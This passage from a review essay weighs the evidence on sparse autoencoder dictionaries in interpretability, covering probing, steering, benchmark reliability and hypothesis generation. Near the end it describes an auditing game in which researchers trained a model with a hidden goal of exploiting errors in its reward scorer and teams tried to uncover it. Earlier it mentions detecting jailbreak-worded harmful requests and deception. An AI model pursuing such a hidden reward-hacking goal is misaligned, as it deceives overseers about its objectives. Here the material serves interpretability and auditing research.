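The most serious mismatch is that a slot machine has one rate of payout, whereas a method can be good at one task and poor at another. Suppose a method succeeds in 90% of discovery tasks and 30% of known-concept tasks, and researchers run five known-concept tests for every discovery test. Its overall success rate is then 40%, and a team that keeps a single tally will eventually drop it, whatever the value of $k$. Because patience can't fix this, the team has to keep a separate tally for each kind of task and run enough discovery tests to make that tally informative. Rich and Gureckis, in *The Attentional Learning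 Trap and How to Avoid It*, found a similar trap in how people learn categories, where a bias can develop because people attend to only some of the features.

Peng and colleagues' defence of dictionaries therefore doesn't depend on the hot stove effect. Even if the negative results were correct, numerous and independent, they could still provide little evidence about using dictionaries for discovery.

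### Perceptrons after 1969

The best-known case of people drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow result comes from the early history of neural networks. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network that learns from examples to classify things. Its simplest form has one layer of adjustable weights. Given two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise.

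A single-layer perceptron that outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, and 0 otherwise, can't compute "exclusive or", which should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0 the output must be 0, so $b \le 0$. When only one input is 1 the output must be 1, so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Since $b$ is not positive, $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is also greater than 0, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Adding a second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can subtract the second signal from the first.

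In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this general kind, such as on deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. They also judged, without proof, that the extension to more layers would be "sterile".

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how the proofs and arguments in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* turned into the official view that AI researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran attributes this view to the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules and by then had its own funding and authority. Researchers closer to the work disagreed considerably about what the results meant. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the official history changed too.

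This explanation involves control over other people's budgets, which the bandit models leave out. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, an official at the US Office of Naval Research, on how much more support ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave symbolic AI than his own office gave Rosenblatt.

People still dispute how much the book mattered. Olazaran's earlier *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) treats the training of multilayer networks as a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back everything else. It also follows the end of the controversy separately for Bernard Widrow's group, the research institute SRI and Rosenblatt. This makes it harder to blame the decline on a single book, because the field would have had a training problem whatever its critics published. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert said he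 was not a neutral observer and compared the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had a part.

The case still comes close to meeting the three conditions for an overcorrection. Effort fell, multilayer networks later proved very useful, and the proofs about simple perceptrons had not ruled them out. But continued work in the 1970s may not have looked better than the alternatives. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hardware to run useful networks twenty years earlier would have been unaffordable. If so, researchers may have concluded too much from the proofs and still lost little by working on something else.

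## Tests where dictionaries lost to simpler methods, and later checks of those tests

As with Minsky and Papert's proofs, the question is how far the negative results on dictionaries generalise. That depends on what each test compared and on whether a better dictionary, or a better way of using one, would have changed the result. Other researchers have since re-examined some of these tests.

### Detecting harmful requests

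Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones unlike those in the training data, because they thought dictionaries might have an advantage there. A linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few clear latents to pick up fewer of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

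The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team put some harmful requests into wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards and placed others inside instructions that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words. The unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) prompts came from other datasets and used different wordings and instructions of these kinds. Some looked toxic but were innocent. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B.

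The score, called AUROC or AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents fitted them and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

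The dictionaries may have lost because they were trained on ordinary text, while the task involved conversations. The team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. It also tried training dictionaries from scratch on chats, replacing some latents with fresh ones, and adding prompts from the probing task, but none of these made a clear further difference.

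The comparison favoured the linear probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on data that a dictionary had helped to clean. Early on, one of the latents that best separated the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed several accidental differences like this before the final comparison. Without the cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned some of these patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such patterns without a dictionary, by looking at which texts in a large collection made a linear probe respond most strongly.

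### What a reconstruction loses

A dictionary's reconstruction can't contain anything about a prompt that the original activations lack. The dictionary calculates the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the activations $x$ alone, so anyone who has $x$ can work out $\hat{x}$. If some rule predicts harmfulness from $\hat{x}$, one can run the dictionary on $x$, apply the rule and do equally well. In the notation of information theory, for any label $y$,

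$$I(\hat{x}; y) \le I(x; y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The reverse doesn't hold, because different activations can have the same reconstruction. Suppose the toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) keeps only the largest coefficient. For the activation vector (3, 4), the coefficients are 3, 4 and 5, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For (4, 3.25), the coefficients are 4, 3.25 and 5, and the reconstruction is again (3, 4). If the first vector comes from a harmless prompt and the second from a harmful one, no classifier given only the reconstructions can tell them apart. A linear probe on the original vectors can, by checking whether the first number is above 3.5.

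In the Google DeepMind experiment, this loss was tiny on familiar prompts and larger on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the original dictionary's reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the activations themselves on familiar kinds of prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar kinds. Finetuning the dictionary on chats reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. A linear probe on the activations put about one pair of prompts in 1,000 in the wrong order, so a drop of 0.048 means getting about one pair in 20 wrong.

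The inequality limits what an ideal classifier could extract, but a real one has to learn from a few thousand examples. A representation with less information may still generalise better if its parts correspond to the right concepts, which is what the team was hoping for.

Marks objected, for a different reason, that even a perfect dictionary might lose. He thought the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. For example, harmful intent might depend on dozens of concepts at once, and then any small set of latents would leave something out.

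A commenter in the same thread added that the model may have its own concept of harmful intent, which overlaps almost completely with the labels' concept but differs in borderline cases. A latent that captured the model's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though the latent would be the better guide to how the model thinks. The commenter suggested testing dictionaries on the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of on labels people chose.

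Smith and colleagues accepted some of this. They wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal dictionary should beat simpler methods. They suggested several explanations for the result and guessed that a mixture was responsible. Better training might help if the latents were blurred or some directions were missing, but it wouldn't if harmful intent isn't a combination of a few basic concepts. The accidental patterns might also have latents as clear as those for the real signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents wouldn't favor the right ones.

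Marks also described a test he would count as fair, in which a person reads what the latents represent and decides which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, with OpenAI's o1 model in place of the person. For each of three tasks on which dictionary probes had done poorly with unfamiliar prompts, they had o1 rank eight latents by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score, by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the third task needed all eight. Three tasks are too few to conclude much from, but the gains were small, even though Marks thought this use of interpretability was the most likely to work.

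### 113 datasets

Detecting harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether the answer to a science question is right, and whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a classifier on them. They compared this with five standard methods that work directly on the activations, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks.

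The main comparison imitates someone choosing among all these methods. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best score on validation data, then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with dictionary probes added. If dictionary probes are sometimes better, and the validation data show when, adding them should raise the test score. Choosing on validation data guards against finding a winner by luck alone, as someone would by trying dozens of dictionaries and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

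With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure selected a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Extra options can lower the score because a method that does well on the validation data by luck sometimes displaces a better one. Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected dictionaries to help under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because flipped labels also make the validation data unreliable, they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression in that test. Dictionary probes still did not meaningfully improve the average score, though the procedure selected them for up to 40 datasets.

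They also tested eight tasks on unfamiliar prompts, such as text in a different language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression often generalised better on these too, which agrees with Google DeepMind's result.

Smith and colleagues interpret these experiments as showing that dictionaries still have an advantage when the labels are very unreliable, and possibly when data are scarce. They also cite Anthropic research that found dictionaries slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. The Anthropic researchers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so their classifier could use evidence scattered through it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method sometimes beats a probe that reads a single token, but doesn't consistently beat one that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from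 reading the whole prompt, which doesn't require a dictionary. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect deceptive behaviour, linear probes again did better than dictionaries.

### Unlearning and steering

A latent that tracks a concept well may still be useless for changing what a model does. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to bioweapons from a model. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, holding related latents at fixed values worked less well than the baselines. The failure may not be general, because the test covered only one kind of knowledge and Smith and colleagues counted unlearning in diffusion models, which mostly generate images, among the few encouraging signs for dictionaries.

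Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods for both detection and steering on 500 concepts. In the steering part, they gave the model ordinary instructions and used each method to bring a particular concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($f$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for including the concept ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

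$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen reused this scoring, and two of their examples show how it works. When they steered with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The answer got 1 for fluency and 2 each for including the concept and following the instruction, so its overall score was 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. When they steered with a latent for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but zero for following the instruction, and therefore zero overall. To score well, a method has to steer strongly enough to bring in the concept, but not so strongly that the model stops following the instruction.

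In Wu and colleagues' comparison, written instructions steered models best, followed by finetuning. Simple methods that use activations were best at detection, including the difference in average activations that researchers use to make steering vectors. Dictionaries were not competitive on either task.

Written instructions have an unfair advantage over dictionaries in one sense, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This matters when judging how good a dictionary is, but not to someone who just wants the model to mention China and can ask for that in a prompt.

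A low steering score can also have causes outside the dictionary. Wu and colleagues relied on existing descriptions of the latents written by language models. If a description is wrong, steering with that latent brings in some other concept, and the answer scores zero even if the direction is good.

### Better labels for the latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) stated their conclusion in their title, *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. They introduced an output score that estimates how well a latent will steer, so researchers can discard unsuitable ones beforehand.

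Jørgensen and Hansen used this score and also replaced the descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag posts by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. A latent that was often active on posts about baseball, and rarely on others, got the label "baseball". They ignored tags with too few posts, dropped latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas by their account Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

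With labels from several of the forums, dictionaries matched LoRA finetuning's score in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but written instructions still scored higher. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' old descriptions, and got results about as poor as the original ones. In another control, the latents their method had selected steered better than random ones even with the old descriptions. So part of the improvement came from choosing latents that steer well rather than from labeling them correctly. The output score made only a modest difference, apparently because matching latents to the tags had already picked out most of the good ones.

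The comparison behind this tie with LoRA favors dictionaries. The LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts, while the dictionary scores come from topics that Jørgensen and Hansen selected because some latent matched them well. Written instructions also scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, possibly because the labels were simpler. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun it. The result also may not carry over to other models, since they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the dictionaries available for it.

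The rating model sometimes scored the dictionaries too low. In one case, steering with a latent for Spain led a model to write a code comment in Spanish, but the rating model gave the output zero for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the rating model favoured particular methods, so these mistakes probably account for little of the gap between dictionaries and simpler methods.

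The larger concession is that these results depend on labelled data. Someone with enough tagged posts about baseball to label a latent could use them to train a baseball probe or make a steering vector in minutes. Dictionaries appealed to researchers partly because they need no labels, but here they do well only with labels. One tagged collection can label many latents at once, which saves some effort, but it would also yield many steering vectors without anyone having to train a dictionary first.

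Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model. They see their method's value mainly in research and don't recommend it for products. Researchers can use steering to check what a dictionary has learned, which they can't do with written instructions. For example, if steering with a latent labeled "baseball" makes the model start talking about baseball, the label is probably right, because a latent that merely happens to be active on posts about baseball shouldn't have that effect.

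### Comparisons with random dictionaries

A dictionary that loses to a linear probe may still have learned something. Measuring how much requires data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by summing about 20 features from a list of 3,200. Their dictionaries had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, matching the data in both respects.

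When all features were equally common, three of the four dictionary designs found almost none of them. One of the three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, although its reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far rarer than others, all four designs captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

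The dictionaries found almost exclusively the most common features, which explains how they could reconstruct so well and miss so much. In the realistic version, a feature's probability was $10^u$, with $u$ spread evenly between −5.5 and −1.2. The most common 9% of features are those with $u$ in the top 0.387 of that range, and their share of all occurrences is

$$1 - 10^{-0.387} \approx 0.59$$

A dictionary that contained only those features would therefore cover more than half of all occurrences. This is awkward for AI safety because the concepts an overseer most wants to find, such as an intention to deceive, are probably rare in the text used to train dictionaries.

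The 9% figure isn't representative of dictionaries in general, because TopK did much better. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would be harder.

The tests on real activations, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, compared ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones. In one version, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, random weights determined what activated each latent, and training could adjust only the threshold and the direction. In a third, training could move the directions slightly, but their cosine similarity with their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more.

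This third version came very close to ordinary dictionaries. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against their 0.90. On causal editing, a test in which researchers swap latents to change one fact about a subject such as Paris without changing the others, it scored 0.73 against their 0.72. On a test of how well a single latent predicts a concept, completely random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, as well as trained ones did. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

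But with a cosine of 0.8, up to 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training, since 0.8² is 0.64. When the directions were completely random, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the reconstructions captured 58% of the variation instead of 85%, so training does teach dictionaries something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and that seems right. A metric that gives nearly the same score to a trained dictionary and a largely random one provides poor evidence that dictionaries work or that they don't.

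### How noisy the benchmarks are

Researchers who design new dictionaries mostly compare them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether six SAEBench metrics give the same dictionary the same score twice, whether scores rise as a dictionary trains, and whether they track the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed. The first involves training a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and then deleting the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that probe minus the damage to the others, so it should be high when latents are specific. The second involves training a probe on deliberately biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are male, then deleting the latents most associated with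 gender and measuring how much of the bias goes away.

Chanin ran each metric five times on one dictionary and changed only the random seed. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted latents had a mean score of 0.094 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.021. Suppose someone now scores two dictionaries once each. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because $s$ itself comes from only five runs, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.776, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

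$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93 \times 0.021 \approx 0.083$$

That is nearly as large as the mean score. If one dictionary scores 0.094, another has to score above 0.177 or below 0.011 before anyone can say with confidence that the two differ. Other metrics are much steadier:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
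| Automated descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Averaging over many runs would reduce the noise, but these two metrics have worse problems. When Chanin deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as dictionaries trained, as if training made them worse. On synthetic data, targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely a dictionary matched the true features. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a perfect dictionary built from the true features.

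Both metrics grew out of the work in which Marks and his co-authors removed the influence of gender from a profession classifier. Chanin's audit means that scores on the standard versions of the task, good or bad, are weak evidence of whether dictionaries are suited to it, though the audit doesn't refute the original result.

The most reliable metric in the audit, built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, still separated versions of the same design poorly. On several other metrics, the winner among four similar dictionaries depended on the random seed used in training. Chanin points out that real improvements can go unnoticed under these conditions. Google DeepMind's team had said that significant progress on the core defects might bring it back to dictionaries, but the team could easily miss that progress if it comes in small steps.

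### Which losses hold

The loss to linear probes is the best supported of these results. Several groups found it on different tasks, and the noise that Chanin measured is too small to explain it. The result applies to concepts that someone can name and label beforehand. For those, a linear probe works better than today's dictionaries and uses fewer resources.

The steering result depended more on how people used the dictionaries. Poor labels and poorly chosen latents made the dictionaries look much worse than necessary, and the size of the gap between them and finetuning is now uncertain. They still perform worse than written instructions. The unlearning result rests on much less evidence than either of these, and the later checks did not cover it.

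Most of the corrections came too late to influence Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025. If the team had known about them, it would have thought better of dictionaries for steering. It would still have had no reason to steer with a dictionary where a written instruction works, and the probing results would have looked the same.

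## Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

In the tests where dictionaries did worse than other methods, researchers chose a concept first and then tried to detect, add or remove it. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are better suited to tasks where someone starts with a question and wants to find the concept that answers it. If so, the negative results are weak evidence about how well dictionaries do at what may be their best use. But finding concepts counts as a residual use only if dictionaries do it better or more cheaply than a language model that reads the texts.

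### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

A known-concept task starts with a concept, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", while a discovery task looks for one, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a news headline. The answer may be something as familiar as surprise, but Peng and colleagues still count it as unknown because the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that surprise, out of everything a headline might contain, would predict clicks.

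Another of their examples is a study of how a language model writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Using a method closely related to dictionaries, the researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active when the model had just finished the first line. The model seemed to have planned its rhyme, and experiments that changed its activations confirmed this. Nobody would have trained a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text without already suspecting that the model was planning the rhyme.

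Errors also do less damage in discovery. A latent for surprise that is inactive on a third of surprising headlines is a poor detector, but a researcher can still use it to form the hypothesis that surprise affects clicks. She can then have people or a language model mark which headlines express surprise, and compare the clicks. This test doesn't use the dictionary, so the headlines the latent missed don't affect the result.

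This argument covers wrong hypotheses but not missing ones. If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, nobody will propose a hypothesis about that concept, and no later check will reveal the gap. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps are most likely for rare concepts.

### From headlines to tested hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for discovery. The same five people later wrote the position paper, so one of its two main success stories is their own work.

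Movva and colleagues took their headlines from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The task was to explain why one headline in a pair did better than the other. They used about 8,800 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, and held out 4,400 for the final test.

They first used an OpenAI model to turn each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text. They trained a dictionary on these embeddings instead of a language model's activations. The dictionary needed only about a thousand latents because it had to cover only headlines, not language in general.

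The next step was to select latents that predict the outcome. If $y_i$ is the outcome for text $i$ and $c_i$ is its list of latent coefficients, the method finds weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \theta \cdot c_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. The penalty sets most weights to zero, as the penalty in a dictionary's training keeps most latents inactive. Movva and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ until only 20 latents had nonzero weights.

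GPT-4o then compared ten headlines on which a latent was strongly active with ten on which it was weakly active, and named a concept that separated them. It did this three times for each latent. Movva and colleagues kept the description that best let GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, tell strong from weak cases among 200 samples.

For the final test, GPT-4o-mini marked which of the 20 concepts appeared in each held-out headline. A regression on all 20 concepts showed which ones predicted clicks after controlling for the others. Because testing 20 hypotheses raises the odds of a false positive, each one had to reach a significance level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

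Fifteen of the 20 passed. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked did better than those that didn't, by 0.16 in average outcome. Headlines did worse if they asked the reader a question (by 0.12) or brought up the environment (by 0.15).

Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much predictive power disappears when a description in words replaces a latent. Let $S_{\text{latent}}$ be the size of the difference in average outcome between texts on which the latent is active and all other texts, and $S_{\text{words}}$ the same for texts that contain the described concept. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

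$$\left| S_{\text{words}} - S_{\text{latent}} \right| \le \frac{1-m}{q}$$

Here $m$ measures agreement between the latent and the concept. It is how often the latent is active when the concept is present or how often the concept is present when the latent is active, whichever is smaller. The denominator $q$ is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the latent is inactive, whichever is smaller.

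Suppose a latent has a difference of 0.20, agreement is 90%, and 95% of texts lack the concept. The bound is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the description must have a difference of at least 0.095. With 70% agreement the bound grows to 0.32, which is more than any difference in the headline study, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the description has a positive difference. Blurred latents are therefore still a problem for discovery, and the held-out test shows whether a particular description works.

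### Topic models and prompting

Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. BERTopic sorts embeddings into clusters and treats each cluster as a topic. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and asks a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model, asks it for hypotheses, and has it propose new ones based on the examples it gets wrong. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three collections: the headlines, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches by US Congress members from both parties.

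| Method | Headlines: hypotheses confirmed | Reviews: hypotheses confirmed | Speeches: hypotheses confirmed | Headlines: AUROC | Speeches: time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.69 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 0.62 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 0.66 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 0.65 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

The dictionary's time includes training on one graphics processor, but the dollar figures cover only language model calls. NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more because a language model has to process the training examples to score each hypothesis, even though they used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches.

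The counts make the dictionary's advantage look larger than the AUROC scores do. When two hypotheses say nearly the same thing, the regression tends to confirm at most one, so a more varied set of hypotheses tends to get a higher count. Variety helps someone looking for ideas, but a method can predict almost as well without it. On the reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better than the dictionary, partly with hypotheses that restated the question. One was that unhappy reviewers express disappointment with the overall dining experience.

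According to Peng and colleagues, using the dictionary also produced better hypotheses than selecting individual numbers from the embeddings.

The method also found things people did not already know. An earlier study of the speeches had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republicans from Democrats. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses for the same speeches. Of these, 33 passed the test, and 28 of the 33 still predicted the speaker's party after controlling for the 300 phrases. For instance, the earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats without explaining why, while the dictionary led to the hypothesis that Democrats criticise oil companies.

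This is the best evidence for dictionaries as a source of hypotheses, but it comes from social science data and the language models of early 2025. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then. A current model that can read thousands of headlines at once might close the gap, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

Other researchers have kept the procedure and changed its statistics. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) modifies the selection step so it can account for other known variables. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines a very large set of candidate concepts with tests designed for that many hypotheses.

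### Comparing models and searching training data

Researchers can also use dictionaries when they have no outcome to predict. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between collections of text. Smith and Nanda, who had helped write Google DeepMind's March 2025 post, were co-authors.

They fed each text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used a ready-made dictionary of 65,536 latents to record which latents were active anywhere in the text. This requires only the text, so it works even for answers from models whose activations are secret. They then compared how often each latent was active in each collection. A language model wrote new descriptions of the 200 latents with the largest differences and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses, which another language model checked against every text.

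On 1,000 chat prompts, this showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases like "Of course!" 51 percentage points more often than the closest of nine other leading models. Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare the answers to each prompt, then grouped the differences it reported. This baseline found Grok-4's offers of help too, with almost exactly the same margin. It was much vaguer about Gemini, and its closest hypothesis, about engaging opening remarks, had a margin of only 13 points. The dictionary covered more of what was distinctive about each model when there were many to compare, but the baselines did as well or slightly better when there were only two. In a test with known answers, GPT-5 was also better than the dictionary at identifying film genres from descriptions.

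The dictionary was more useful for finding unexpected combinations of concepts. For every pair of latents $i$ and $j$, Jiang and colleagues computed

$$\frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where $p$ is the share of texts on which a latent, or both latents together, are active. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and the 10 Croatian texts are among those 20. The score is log 50 / log 100, or about 0.85. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions had different meanings. They planted a few patterns like the Croatian one in a collection of 1,000 texts. The dictionary recovered them, while a language model found them for some orderings of the texts and missed them for others.

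Jiang and colleagues then searched 10,000 examples from the data used to finetune Tulu 3, an open language model. They found that mathematical prompts were correlated with a latent for "hope" in the answers, because many of those answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this. When they tested Tulu 3 on new prompts, they found that it had learned to write the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes did so for programming questions too. The sentence came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples. It is unclear whether Tulu 3's developers wanted it to learn the sentence. Once the researchers had the hypothesis, they could test it by reading Tulu 3's answers, which is consistent with Peng and colleagues' argument.

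A more serious example comes from preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers train models on the choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries to work out which traits people favored in seven of these datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of what people preferred.

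Some of these preferences are unsafe. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The method found this pattern without anyone having to guess it first, though someone might have. The researchers used what they learned from the dictionary to relabel the harmful examples, and reported a 37% gain in safety with no loss in general performance.

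### Better baselines and the cost of training

In 2025, Marks and his colleagues ran an auditing game that tested discovery under more realistic conditions. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The team that could only talk to the model failed. The other three, which could examine its activations and training data, succeeded using dictionaries among other methods.

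The game shows that dictionaries can help with an audit, but not that this audit required them. The successful teams also had the training data, and Marks and his colleagues reported that searching those data by meaning was a good baseline in the game. Such a search needs only an embedding for each document and a question to compare it with. But outside auditors rarely see a company's training data, so a dictionary might still be valuable to someone who has a model's weights but not its data, although the game did not isolate that case.

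*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested, in three settings, methods for comparing models that need only the models' answers. An improved language-model baseline produced hypotheses that generalised about as well as those from the dictionary method of Jiang and colleagues, and were about as interesting. Its hypotheses also tended to be more abstract, which could be better or worse depending on what the user wants to know. Part of the advantage that Jiang and colleagues reported therefore probably came from their choice of baselines, much as earlier claims for dictionaries had looked stronger before anyone tried a good probe.

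If the hypotheses are about equally good, cost decides. Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens that each method processed, in millions:

| Comparison | Dictionary | Language model, then summary | Language model, then clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten leading models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A finetuned model and its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without a note about testing or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

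The dictionary saves the most tokens when there are many models, because it can process each answer once and reuse the result. But these figures leave out the compute needed to train it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes as much compute as processing a billion tokens with a language model. Compared with the summary baseline, the dictionary saves 21.8 million tokens each time someone compares ten models, so it would take 46 comparisons to make up for the training. With two models it saves 1 million, so it would take 1,000.

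Rajamanoharan apparently wrote the March 2025 reply to Marks, which gave the resources dictionaries need up front as one reason to doubt them. He added that black-box techniques, which need no access to a model's activations, often gave good enough explanations, although he thought this might change.

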